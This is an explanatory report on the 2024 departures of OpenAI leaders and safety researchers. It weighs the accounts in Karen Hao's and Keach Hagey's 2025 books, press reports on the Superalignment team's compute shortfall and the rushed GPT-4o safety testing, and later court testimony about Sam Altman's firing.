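# How books and reports of 2025 explained the 2024 departures from OpenAI

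## Who left OpenAI in 2024 and the reasons given at the time

OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, lost much of its leadership in 2024. The chief scientist and the head of alignment (research on making AI systems act as people intend) left in May. A cofounder followed in August, and the chief technology officer and two research executives resigned on the same day in September. Many less prominent researchers also left. Three works from 2025 differ on whether people left over safety, a struggle for control of the company, or the usual reasons people change jobs. These are *Empire of AI* by the journalist Karen Hao, *The Optimist* by the journalist Keach Hagey, and *The OpenAI Files* by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. The statements people made when they left provide a baseline for comparing the three accounts.

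### The company they left

A nonprofit wholly controlled the for-profit company that sold OpenAI's products. The nonprofit's directors could hire and fire the chief executive, and most of them had no financial stake in the business. Salib (2024) explained in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that their main duty was to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), not to shareholders. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

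In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, served as interim chief executive for a few days, as O'Brien (2024) recalled in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*. Investors and employees pressed for Altman's return, and within days he and Brockman were back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had joined in the firing and then apologised for it. He remained chief scientist but left the board, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Employees call the episode "the Blip".

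Sutskever also led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people, and it lasted ten months. Its plan, which Leike discussed on the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then use that system to solve the rest of the problem within four years. OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of its compute (computing power for training models and running experiments). *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said the company never kept that promise.

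### Nine exits, one of them temporary

The table gives the reason each person stated in public. Brockman took leave and did not resign.

| Person | Role | Date in 2024 | Stated reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time of AGI | AI Futures Project |
| Ilya Sutskever | Cofounder, chief scientist, Superalignment co-lead | 14 May | A personally meaningful project | Safe Superintelligence, a new company |
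| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, Superalignment co-lead | Announced 14 May, last day 16 May | Disagreement with leadership over priorities, above all safety | Anthropic, a rival AI company |
| John Schulman | Cofounder, head of alignment science | 5 August | More focus on alignment, and hands-on technical work | Anthropic, then Murati's startup |
| Greg Brockman | Cofounder, president | 5 August (leave of absence) | Rest after nine years | Leave to run to the end of the year |
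| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | 25 September | Time and space to explore | Own startup |
| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | 25 September | A break | None named in the farewell note |
| Barret Zoph | Vice president of research | 25 September | A personal career decision | None named in the farewell note |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Announced 23 October, last day 25 October | Independence, and freedom to publish | Planned work at an AI policy nonprofit |

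Only Kokotajlo and Leike blamed the company outright. Leike first posted two words, "I resigned", and explained them three days later in a thread that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reproduced in full in *OpenAI*. Leike wrote of having disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. According to the thread, the Superalignment team had struggled to get compute, and "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also wanted more work on security, monitoring and societal impact. The thread criticized OpenAI's leadership in general and never named Altman. *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI* (Hetzner, 2024) gave a journalist's interpretation of it in saying that Leike had "skewered Altman's leadership".

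In an online profile, Kokotajlo attributes the departure to lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave as AGI drew near, a concern about future conduct rather than any particular product. Kokotajlo gave a fuller account to Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI*. The doubts began before the November 2023 firing, and the loss of three safety-minded directors afterwards "sealed the deal". It then felt to Kokotajlo as though Altman and Brockman were consolidating power, though Kokotajlo admitted not knowing what went on behind the scenes. Safety and control are hard to separate in this case, since Kokotajlo feared for safety partly because of who now held power.

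In his farewell, by contrast, Sutskever called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and expressed confidence that its leaders, Altman among them, would build AGI that is safe and beneficial. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, took this to mean that Sutskever did not leave over safety. That reading fits the wording of the farewell, but the personally meaningful project turned out to be a company called Safe Superintelligence, so he was still interested in safety.

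Schulman's departure is the hardest to classify. Schulman had taken over Leike's work in May, so OpenAI lost two heads of alignment in under three months, both to Anthropic. But Schulman denied leaving because OpenAI neglected alignment, in a post that Goldman (2025) quoted in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*: "I’m not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." Schulman added that company leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Someone can want to do hands-on research with colleagues focused on the same topic without thinking that their old employer neglects it. Schulman also left Anthropic after about five months to join Murati, for reasons that Goldman could not establish. This second move makes it harder to treat alignment as the whole explanation for the first.

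The three September notes, which Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* printed in full, contain no criticism. Murati thanked Altman and Brockman for their trust and wrote of wanting "to create the time and space to do my own exploration". By October, according to press reports that Goldman cites, Murati was in talks to raise more than $100 million for a startup. McGrew wanted a break after eight years and saw the release of o1, a model trained to reason through problems, as a fitting place to stop. Zoph called leaving a personal decision about "the next phase of my career", as Schulman had seven weeks earlier. The two had built a team together, and one may have borrowed the wording from the other, or it may just be common in such notes.

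Brundage gave the fullest account, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, but declined to rank the reasons. Brundage wanted to publish on more topics than OpenAI's review process made practical, to be free of the bias that comes from working for a company one studies, and to stop repeating advice that executives and the board had already heard. Brundage also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world is not ready either, but added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this and that being unready now is different from being off track.

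Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say in published research. Brundage's own account was milder. Brundage said that some limits are reasonable in industry and mentioned having helped write OpenAI's, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much."

### How Altman and OpenAI explained the exits

OpenAI's explanation varied depending on who was leaving. When Sutskever left, Altman called him a dear friend who had something personally meaningful to work on, in a message to staff that OpenAI (2024) published. Altman did not mention his own firing six months earlier.

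Altman first responded to Leike's thread by conceding the point ("he's right we have a lot more to do") and promising a longer reply. In that reply, Brockman and Altman listed what OpenAI had done to raise awareness of AGI's risks, to release GPT-4 safely and to test models for catastrophic dangers. They also wrote that they would delay releases if safety required it. They did not address the compute shortage or the charge that products came first, and Mowshowitz found nothing new in the reply. His judgement seems fair, because they defended the company's general record, while Leike had complained about how it had divided its resources in recent months.

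OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team the same week. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said this change had begun "weeks ago". If so, the team was already being absorbed into OpenAI's other research while Leike and Sutskever still ran it, and the reorganisation may have contributed to their departures, though nobody involved said so publicly at the time.

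In September Altman sent staff a note explaining three resignations at once. He said the decisions were independent and amicable, and called leading OpenAI "all-consuming" and "relentless". He conceded that the abruptness was not natural, and passed on Murati's reasons for it: there is never a good time, a slower exit would have leaked, and she wanted to go while the company was doing well. Two details in the note complicate the claim that the decisions were independent. Altman had learned of Murati's decision only that morning, and its timing led the company to announce all three departures together. McGrew's successor was also stepping up "sooner than we thought".

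The same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to turn its core business into a for-profit benefit corporation that the nonprofit board would no longer control. Onstage in Turin the next day, Altman denied that the departures were connected to the plan. "This is just about people being ready for new chapters in their lives," he said, according to Bloomberg (2024). The Star's *OpenAI CEO denies exec departures linked to restructuring* (2024) reports both the denial and the plan. The timing proves little, because talk of restructuring had been in the news for weeks and almost any resignation that month would have coincided with it. But Altman was also a poor source on Murati's motives, since her decision had come as a surprise only a day earlier. Her spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that burnout and management struggles had played no role, but that doesn't explain why she left.

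OpenAI reorganised again when Brundage left, splitting up the AGI Readiness team. Brundage worked on moving some of the team's projects to a Mission Alignment team that Altman had announced the day Murati resigned. OpenAI has since disbanded that team too, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

### Rival readings in the press of 2024

Salib, a law professor, made the most careful case that the May departures were about safety. Salib reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work for a researcher who believed AI could be catastrophic, because it had the leading models, the talent and the money. Leaving meant giving up perhaps the best chance to solve the problem, so such a researcher would go only if the company had clearly stopped supporting safety work. Salib rejected the possibility that OpenAI had sensibly wound down an obsolete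 team, because Sutskever and Leike could then easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable.

The argument from career incentives rests on a weak premise, that OpenAI was the best place for a researcher. Leike and Schulman both went straight to a competitor to continue alignment research, and Sutskever's new company had raised $1 billion by September. With alternatives like these, a researcher could leave over a fairly modest disagreement and lose little. Leike's thread is better evidence for Salib's conclusion than this argument is.

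Other reporters focused on Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* summarised a story from the news site Vox, which quoted an anonymous insider who described trust "collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". The Decoder objected that most staff had backed Altman in November 2023, which suggested no widespread problem with the leadership. This objection holds for the company as a whole, but the staff's support is little evidence of what a small group of safety researchers thought half a year later.

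In September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Only one person is left from this iconic photo*, tied the exits more directly to the firing. Of four executives photographed in March 2023, only Altman was still at work. Sutskever and Murati had reportedly helped bring about the firing, but Brockman had quit in solidarity with Altman, so a purge of opponents does not explain his absence. Quiroz-Gutierrez also did not say that Schulman, McGrew or Zoph had any part in the firing. The firing itself is hard to attribute to safety or power alone. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed it, found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, while Toner complained publicly that Altman had given directors wrong information about safety processes, according to NBC DFW.

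Colin Fraser, one of the commentators Mowshowitz collected, offered a more mundane explanation. Fraser thought OpenAI had become a business selling access to ChatGPT and could not afford open-ended research into scenarios Fraser regarded as science fiction. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI was so good at raising capital that it did not lack the money, and that a clash of cultures was a better explanation. Goldman noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered fears of AGI overblown. If they were right, OpenAI had reason to shrink its long-term safety work, which bears on whether the people who left were justified but does not explain why they left.

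### Why a polite farewell is weak evidence

Most of the statements in the table are warm, but they are weak evidence against the safety explanation because nearly everyone who resigns has reasons to be warm. People who leave still have friends at the company and may soon need investors or references. OpenAI's staff had a further reason, since under the exit agreement they could lose their vested equity (shares already earned) if they refused to promise not to criticise the company.

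Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of contented people and 80% of aggrieved people write a friendly note when they resign. A reader who thought a grievance was 50% likely should lower that estimate only slightly, to 47%, after reading such a note.

The opposite inference, that people who left were hiding their real reasons, is no more reliable. In May 2024 some observers took Leike's bare "I resigned" as a veiled warning from someone who wasn't free to speak, and within days Leike more or less confirmed it. But if everyone's statements are read this way, praise becomes a sign of pressure and silence a sign of protest, so no statement could count against the theory. McGrew may just have been tired. Kokotajlo, who had good reason to see a pattern, told Goldman that they could not speak to the reasoning behind all of the resignations.

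Specific claims that people didn't have to make are better evidence than their tone. Schulman could have just thanked colleagues but also denied a particular motive, and Sutskever could have left out the sentence about safe AGI. Either may have been trying to leave on good terms, but each would have had to volunteer something false to do it, which is a bigger step than not mentioning a complaint. Leike's criticism deserves weight for a similar reason, because making it had drawbacks for Leike and no obvious benefit. It is strong evidence of why Leike left, but it needs more support as evidence of how OpenAI treated safety, since Leike ran the team that had been short of compute.

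## What the two books say about the safety researchers who left

Hao and Hagey each interviewed many OpenAI insiders, so their books can be used to check Leike's complaint that the company kept safety work short of resources. Both books came out in May 2025, a year after Leike left. They largely agree on how Altman behaved but explain the loss of the safety researchers differently. Hao attributes it to one faction losing a fight inside the company, and Hagey to OpenAI becoming a more conventional business that had less use for them.

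### Who talked to Hao and Hagey

*The Optimist* (Hagey, 2025) draws on more than two hundred interviews. Altman cooperated with the book, as did members of his family, friends and many of the main characters. For that reason, The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* calls it "the authorised version", though "no hagiography".

Hao had much less help. OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after she wrote a critical profile of it, and its communications team later withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its headquarters. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that she still interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees, and used company memos and Slack messages. Big Think puts the total at more than 260 people employed by or close to the company, which probably includes the competitors and critics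 whom Deck counts separately. These numbers can't be compared directly with Hagey's, because one person can give several interviews.

Both ways of working have drawbacks. Transformer's *Book Review* of both books found Hagey "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word". Hao has the opposite problem, since people who talk to a reporter their employer shuns are probably unhappier than the average employee. Neither book establishes what Altman thinks. Haggstrom (2025), in *On Sam Altman*, complained that Altman remains "an opaque and distant character" in Hagey's book. None of the 90-odd insiders could tell Hao definitively what he believes, according to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*.

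Much of the evidence about the safety teams comes from anonymous sources. Those who spoke to Kahn about the Superalignment team stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both. Anonymous interviews are fairly good evidence of events. If several people agree that an executive turned down their requests, it probably happened. The interviews are weaker evidence of motives, because a colleague can report what Leike said in a meeting but can only guess at what finally made him resign.

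Readers also can't tell how many separate witnesses there are. Transformer reports that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book, but this is less reassuring if the same person described the same meeting to both of them. Documents can provide a separate check, though they can also be wrong. Hao told The Intercept that she had corrected a water-use comparison that was off by a factor of 1,000 because a Chilean government document had used the wrong unit. That error doesn't affect her chapters about OpenAI's staff.

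### Hao's sequence of events

Hao's chapter "Reckoning" starts after Altman's return, when Sutskever had stopped coming to the office, the new board was on Altman's side, and the people most worried about catastrophe had lost their strongest advocates. Kahn's sources also said Sutskever never returned to work after the firing failed. They said he played no role in directing the Superalignment team after Thanksgiving, although he didn't formally leave until May, and that he was the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. If they are right, Leike ran the team without its most powerful member for more than half of the ten months it existed.

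Altman's plans for a chip company then alarmed the remaining safety staff. More chips would let AI companies train bigger models sooner, leaving less time to work out how to control them. Leike later described the episode on the record to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for their April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted five to seven trillion dollars for the venture, and many employees learned of it that way. "Everyone was, like, 'Wait, what?'" Leike recalled. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike sent a message urging him not to imply an approval that the project didn't have.

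The third step is the testing of GPT-4o, a model that works with text, speech and images. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, days before Leike left. Three anonymous sources told the Washington Post that the safety team felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

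A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for such dangers, gave a more mixed account. A single week was enough to complete the tests, but the timing was "squeezed", according to the Sun Journal's version of the story. The same person said this was "just not the best way to do it", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that OpenAI conceded the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied cutting corners.

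The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a longer effort. More than 100 outside testers tried versions of the model from early March to late June, continuing for weeks after the launch. This testing was separate from the company's own tests for catastrophic risk, so both accounts can be true.

The rushed testing of GPT-4o can't explain all the exits in Hao's chapter, because William Saunders, a research engineer, resigned in February and Kokotajlo in April, both before the model came out. The testing may have been the latest case of something they already disliked. Saunders described on a podcast a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, according to the Sun Journal. Leike also described a long-running disagreement in his thread. Hao's sequence is more convincing as an account of growing frustration than as an explanation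 of which events drove out which people.

### Doomers and Boomers

Hao calls the people who mainly fear catastrophe from AGI "Doomers" and those who mainly want to build it fast "Boomers". She considers them two factions of the same faith. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she said that both believe AGI is possible and coming soon, and both conclude that they should control it themselves. She asks members of both camps to explain exactly how AGI would bring about utopia or extinction, and says they cannot.

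She also thinks AGI is too vague a concept to support either prediction. She told The Intercept that Altman presents AGI to consumers as a wonderful digital assistant and to Congress as a cure for cancer, while OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in revenue. She has described employees whose voices quivered when they spoke of AGI destroying humanity, and she doesn't think the fear is fake, but she argues that even sincere fear helps the company attract staff and money.

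The idea of two factions with a shared ambition explains some of what people did next. Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, so both went on building advanced AI somewhere they had more say over it. The idea fits Kokotajlo and Saunders less well, because they wanted the state to set limits and so weren't just trying to take control from a rival faction. In August 2024, according to Goldman, they wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, and said that OpenAI's objections to it "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo described a plan from 2022 in which AI companies would measure long-term risks and make voluntary commitments that would later be a template for legislation.

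Transformer criticised Hao for dismissing catastrophic risk as speculative and a distraction. It also rejected her argument that AGI is absurd because nobody can define intelligence, pointing out that most definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, refer to what a system can do in the economy. Deck admired the book as a corrective to hype and predictions of doom, and agreed with Hao that the most pressing harms are already here.

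Transformer's objection matters for explaining the departures mainly because the labels affect how readers interpret a complaint. Whether OpenAI gave a team the compute it had promised is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on when or whether AGI arrives. Yet once Leike is called a Doomer, his remarks about chips or testing time start to look like expressions of faith. Hao's reporting on such matters is more useful than her labels for the people involved.

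### Hagey's account of a more conventional company

Hagey's chapter "Prometheus Unbound" covers the same months but pays more attention to investors and governance. Altman's firing had shown that a nonprofit board could nearly destroy the company in a weekend, and few investors would put billions into a business with that weakness. Altman therefore tried to make OpenAI more normal by bringing in directors from the corporate world and moving towards a for-profit structure. People tied to effective altruism lost their place at OpenAI as a result. The movement tries to do the most good with given resources, and part of it prioritizes preventing human extinction.

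Hagey's remark that Altman would begin by removing the effective altruists could refer to directors or to employees. It accompanies her account of the new board appointments, so it probably means directors. If so, the remark is evidence about who governed OpenAI and doesn't show that Altman dismissed researchers for their beliefs. Safety researchers did lose sympathetic directors when the board changed, but a researcher who resigns for that reason still chooses to leave.

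Hagey also doesn't blame effective altruists for the firing. Her Wall Street Journal excerpt attributes it to Altman's conduct, though it opens with the investor Peter Thiel warning Altman at dinner that effective altruists had convinced half the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, called Thiel's story false and worried that readers would stop reading after it. If Hagey is right, people associated with the movement lost influence after a crisis that wasn't about their beliefs.

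Goldman's reporting is consistent with OpenAI becoming a more conventional company. In the months before August 2024, OpenAI hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a former Meta executive to run strategic initiatives. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of AGI. The two explanations overlap here, because a company courting investors and lawmakers has ordinary reasons to control what its staff publish, and that control most affects people who study how its products could lead to disaster.

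Hagey's account relies less on hostility than Hao's. But Haggstrom points out that Altman spoke openly about extinction risk until November 2023 and then went quiet, and that the book doesn't explain whether this was because of new evidence or business caution. Knowing which would help show whether safety staff had lost an argument or had just become inconvenient.

### How much compute the Superalignment team received

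OpenAI had pledged the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Kahn's half a dozen sources said the company broke this promise. According to them, the team's chips came from an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Teams could request extra "flex" compute between budgets, but executives routinely rejected this team's requests. The sources said McGrew delivered the refusals and Murati helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

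The New Yorker later reported that four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to Mowshowitz's quotations. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%, and the source gave three possible schedules as examples. The table compares these schedules with the New Yorker's figure, assuming that the company's total compute stayed constant.

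| Possible meaning of the pledge | Team's share in the first year | What 1% to 2% amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20% | 5% to 10% of the promised share |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | 20% to 40% of the promised share |
| 1% or 2% for three years, then the bulk in the fourth | 1% to 2% | All of the first year's share |

If OpenAI's total compute grew after July 2023, the company came somewhat closer to meeting its pledge. The pledge was a share of the compute it had secured by that month, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute during the team's life. If the total had reached two and a half times its July 2023 level, 2% of it would equal 5% of the original amount, enough to meet the second schedule. The total would have had to reach ten times that level to meet the first.

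The third schedule would excuse OpenAI entirely if the company had not dissolved the team after ten months, long before the fourth year. It is also hard to reconcile with what Murati reportedly told Leike when he complained to her about the shortage. She told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She would have had no reason to say this if OpenAI was planning to deliver most of the compute later.

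OpenAI denies the researchers' belief that it reserved better hardware for work that made money, but that denial concerns the reason for the shortage more than its size. There may also be fewer than ten witnesses across the two reports, because the team had only about 25 people left when it closed and some of the New Yorker's four sources may have been among Kahn's six. Still, the reports, published two years apart, agree that the team received far less compute than it expected. They support Leike's complaint about compute, but not every explanation given for the shortage.

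Kahn's sources disagree about when the trouble began. Five said that access to compute got worse after the board fired Altman, which fits Hao's story of a faction losing power. One said the problems had been there from the start. If so, OpenAI was already putting other work first when Sutskever still had his influence, and losing the boardroom fight can't be the whole explanation. Both accounts could be true if a bad situation got worse. Murati's part in the refusals also complicates the idea of two camps, since she was one of the people who had complained to the board about Altman.

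Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Some researchers had presumably stayed at OpenAI because of what the team promised them, and they had less reason to stay once they stopped believing those promises.

### Kokotajlo's count of the safety staff

Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left, a loss of about 47%. Both numbers are approximate, so the true loss could easily be, for example, 39% (a fall from 28 to 17) or 53% (a fall from 32 to 15).

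It is also unclear whom Kokotajlo counted. Kahn put the Superalignment team alone at about 25 people in May, so Kokotajlo's total of 30 for the whole company suggests that he defined AGI safety work narrowly. Goldman notes that other employees worked on the safety of current models, and that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

The figure also needs a comparison with turnover in the rest of OpenAI. If, hypothetically, 20% of all staff left over the same months, about six of the 30 safety researchers would have left anyway, and the unexplained loss would be eight. A loss of 14 would be ordinary only if the whole company had lost nearly half its staff, so safety researchers probably did leave at an unusual rate. The company-wide rate would show how unusual, but the rate for OpenAI's other researchers would be a better comparison, because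 rival labs were trying to hire them too.

A high rate of departures doesn't show that everyone left for the same reason. Goldman's list includes Schulman, who had denied leaving over a lack of support for alignment research. Kokotajlo suspected that most of the others shared the view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. OpenAI did not dispute the count, but replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that debate about the risks was crucial.

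### Whether OpenAI purged its safety researchers

Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had been "effectively purged" after the failed attempt to fire Altman. He said most of its strongest alignment researchers had left, along with most of those known for warning that AI might kill everyone. People who disagreed with the company's new tone, or opposed Altman, "were shown the door". But he thought OpenAI still had many excellent people working on safety and had handled its releases more responsibly than many of its competitors.

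"Purged" reasonably describes the result if Kokotajlo's count is roughly right, but saying that Altman purged these people requires evidence that he or other executives wanted them gone. The rejected requests for compute are some evidence of this, but an executive who wanted the chips for products would have rejected them too. And when OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, it told the remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company, according to Kahn.

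In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes seriously considered whether this reorganisation made sense, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt it. Later remarks give the critics some support. Altman told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", according to Tech Brew. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That’s not, like, a thing." These remarks show how far OpenAI had moved from its 2023 language, but they came two years after the departures and don't show that anyone had planned for researchers to leave.

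Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI until April 2024, described gradual departures rather than a purge. "It’s not been like a coordinated thing," he told Goldman. "I think it’s just people sort of individually giving up." He held the company responsible because he thought it was increasingly marginalising people who focused on AGI safety. But his doubts predated the firing, and he regretted not leaving sooner.

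## What the two books say about the senior leaders who left

Leike and Kokotajlo explained in public why they resigned. Most of the senior leaders who left in 2024 gave friendlier and vaguer reasons, so people trying to explain those exits tend to go back to Altman's firing in November 2023. In Hagey's account, as Transformer summarises it, Sutskever and Murati instigated the firing, and Hao's reporting largely agrees. Before the two books, many people had assumed that the independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, turned on Altman by themselves. Sutskever and Murati had both left OpenAI by the end of 2024, perhaps because they had tried to remove Altman and failed.

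### What Murati and Sutskever told the directors

The books differ slightly on how Murati and Sutskever came to speak with Toner. In Hao's *Empire of AI*, according to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, Murati met Toner for coffee in late September 2023 and remarked that Altman was pushing the company to ship so fast that something bad could happen. Sutskever later phoned Toner for the first time. In Hagey's book, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Sutskever phoned Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati.

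The order affects how far Murati volunteered her complaints. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) recalled in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that she denied through a lawyer in 2024 that she had approached the board to get Altman fired, and told staff that she gave feedback when directors contacted her. A coffee at which she raised one worry fits her denial to the press, but fits less well with what she told staff.

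Most of Murati's complaints were about daily management. She told Toner that Altman would say whatever got people to do what he wanted and, if that failed, would "undermine you or destroy your credibility". Brockman officially reported to her but took their disagreements straight to Altman. When she objected, Altman brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until she said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board, according to Mowshowitz's list of the facts in Hagey's Wall Street Journal excerpt. Hao adds that Murati would plan around what OpenAI could realistically deliver, then discover that Altman had privately promised Microsoft, the company's biggest partner, something larger or sooner.

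Sutskever complained that Altman set executives against each other. Altman had promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a rising researcher, that they could direct the company's research, and the confusion wasted months of work. Altman also told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, but McCauley had not said that. In Hao's account, Toner suggested milder remedies, such as clearer performance targets, but Sutskever thought Altman would meet any formal target without changing his behavior.

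### How the books compare with later evidence

Readers could later check much of this against court evidence. Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder who now runs a competitor, sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The lawyers chose their questions for that purpose, but the witnesses were under oath.

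Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirms that he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

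Much of the memo's case came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he got most or all of the screenshots from her. He also repeated, without checking, her claims that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman once ran, and that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Murati had heard the Y Combinator claim from the executive Brad Lightcap. Asked why he had not spoken to the people the memo named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He added that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

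The memo and Murati's own complaints are therefore not independent sources where they overlap. Some of the other evidence is stronger, because McCauley knew whether she had asked for Toner's removal, and Toner herself checked one of Altman's claims about safety approvals.

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation drew on another set of notes. Farrow and Marantz described memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI years earlier and cofounded Anthropic, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever testified that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever considered this unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's terms. The similar complaints from Sutskever and Amodei carry some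 weight because the two disagreed with each other, though both also had an interest in who ran research.

Murati's recorded testimony, which the court heard in May 2026, supports the books on Altman's conduct but makes her sound less like a conspirator. She said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he had undermined her and was sometimes deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify firing him. Khaleej Times reports that she accused Altman of "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* applies the phrase to Musk. Her other remarks support the same criticism of Altman even without that phrase.

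| Account in the books | Later testimony | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Murati supplied much of the evidence | Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from her | Close |
| Sutskever had waited for a board that might replace Altman | He confirmed this, and had considered removing Altman for at least a year | Close |
| Sutskever expected employees to cheer | He expected no strong feelings either way | Hagey's version is too strong |
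| Altman misreported legal advice about a safety review | Murati said his account didn't match the lawyer's | Close, but it rests on Murati |
| Murati helped instigate the firing | She criticised Altman but wanted him to stay | Partial |

The last row matters most for explaining her exit. Hao reports that Murati told the directors she was comfortable with their decision and agreed to be interim chief executive. Hagey reports that the directors never told her the full case against Altman. She could have accepted the decision at first and changed her mind when the company began to fall apart. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman texted her during that period to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied "Sam this is very bad". Her testimony describes something like reporting a boss's misconduct without wanting him fired.

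### Safety approvals and trust

The complaints about safety approvals are the hardest to classify. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint deployment safety board was supposed to review new products before release. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the required approval. The directors learned of this from an employee rather than from Altman, according to the summary of Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* on Pedro Doria's wiki.

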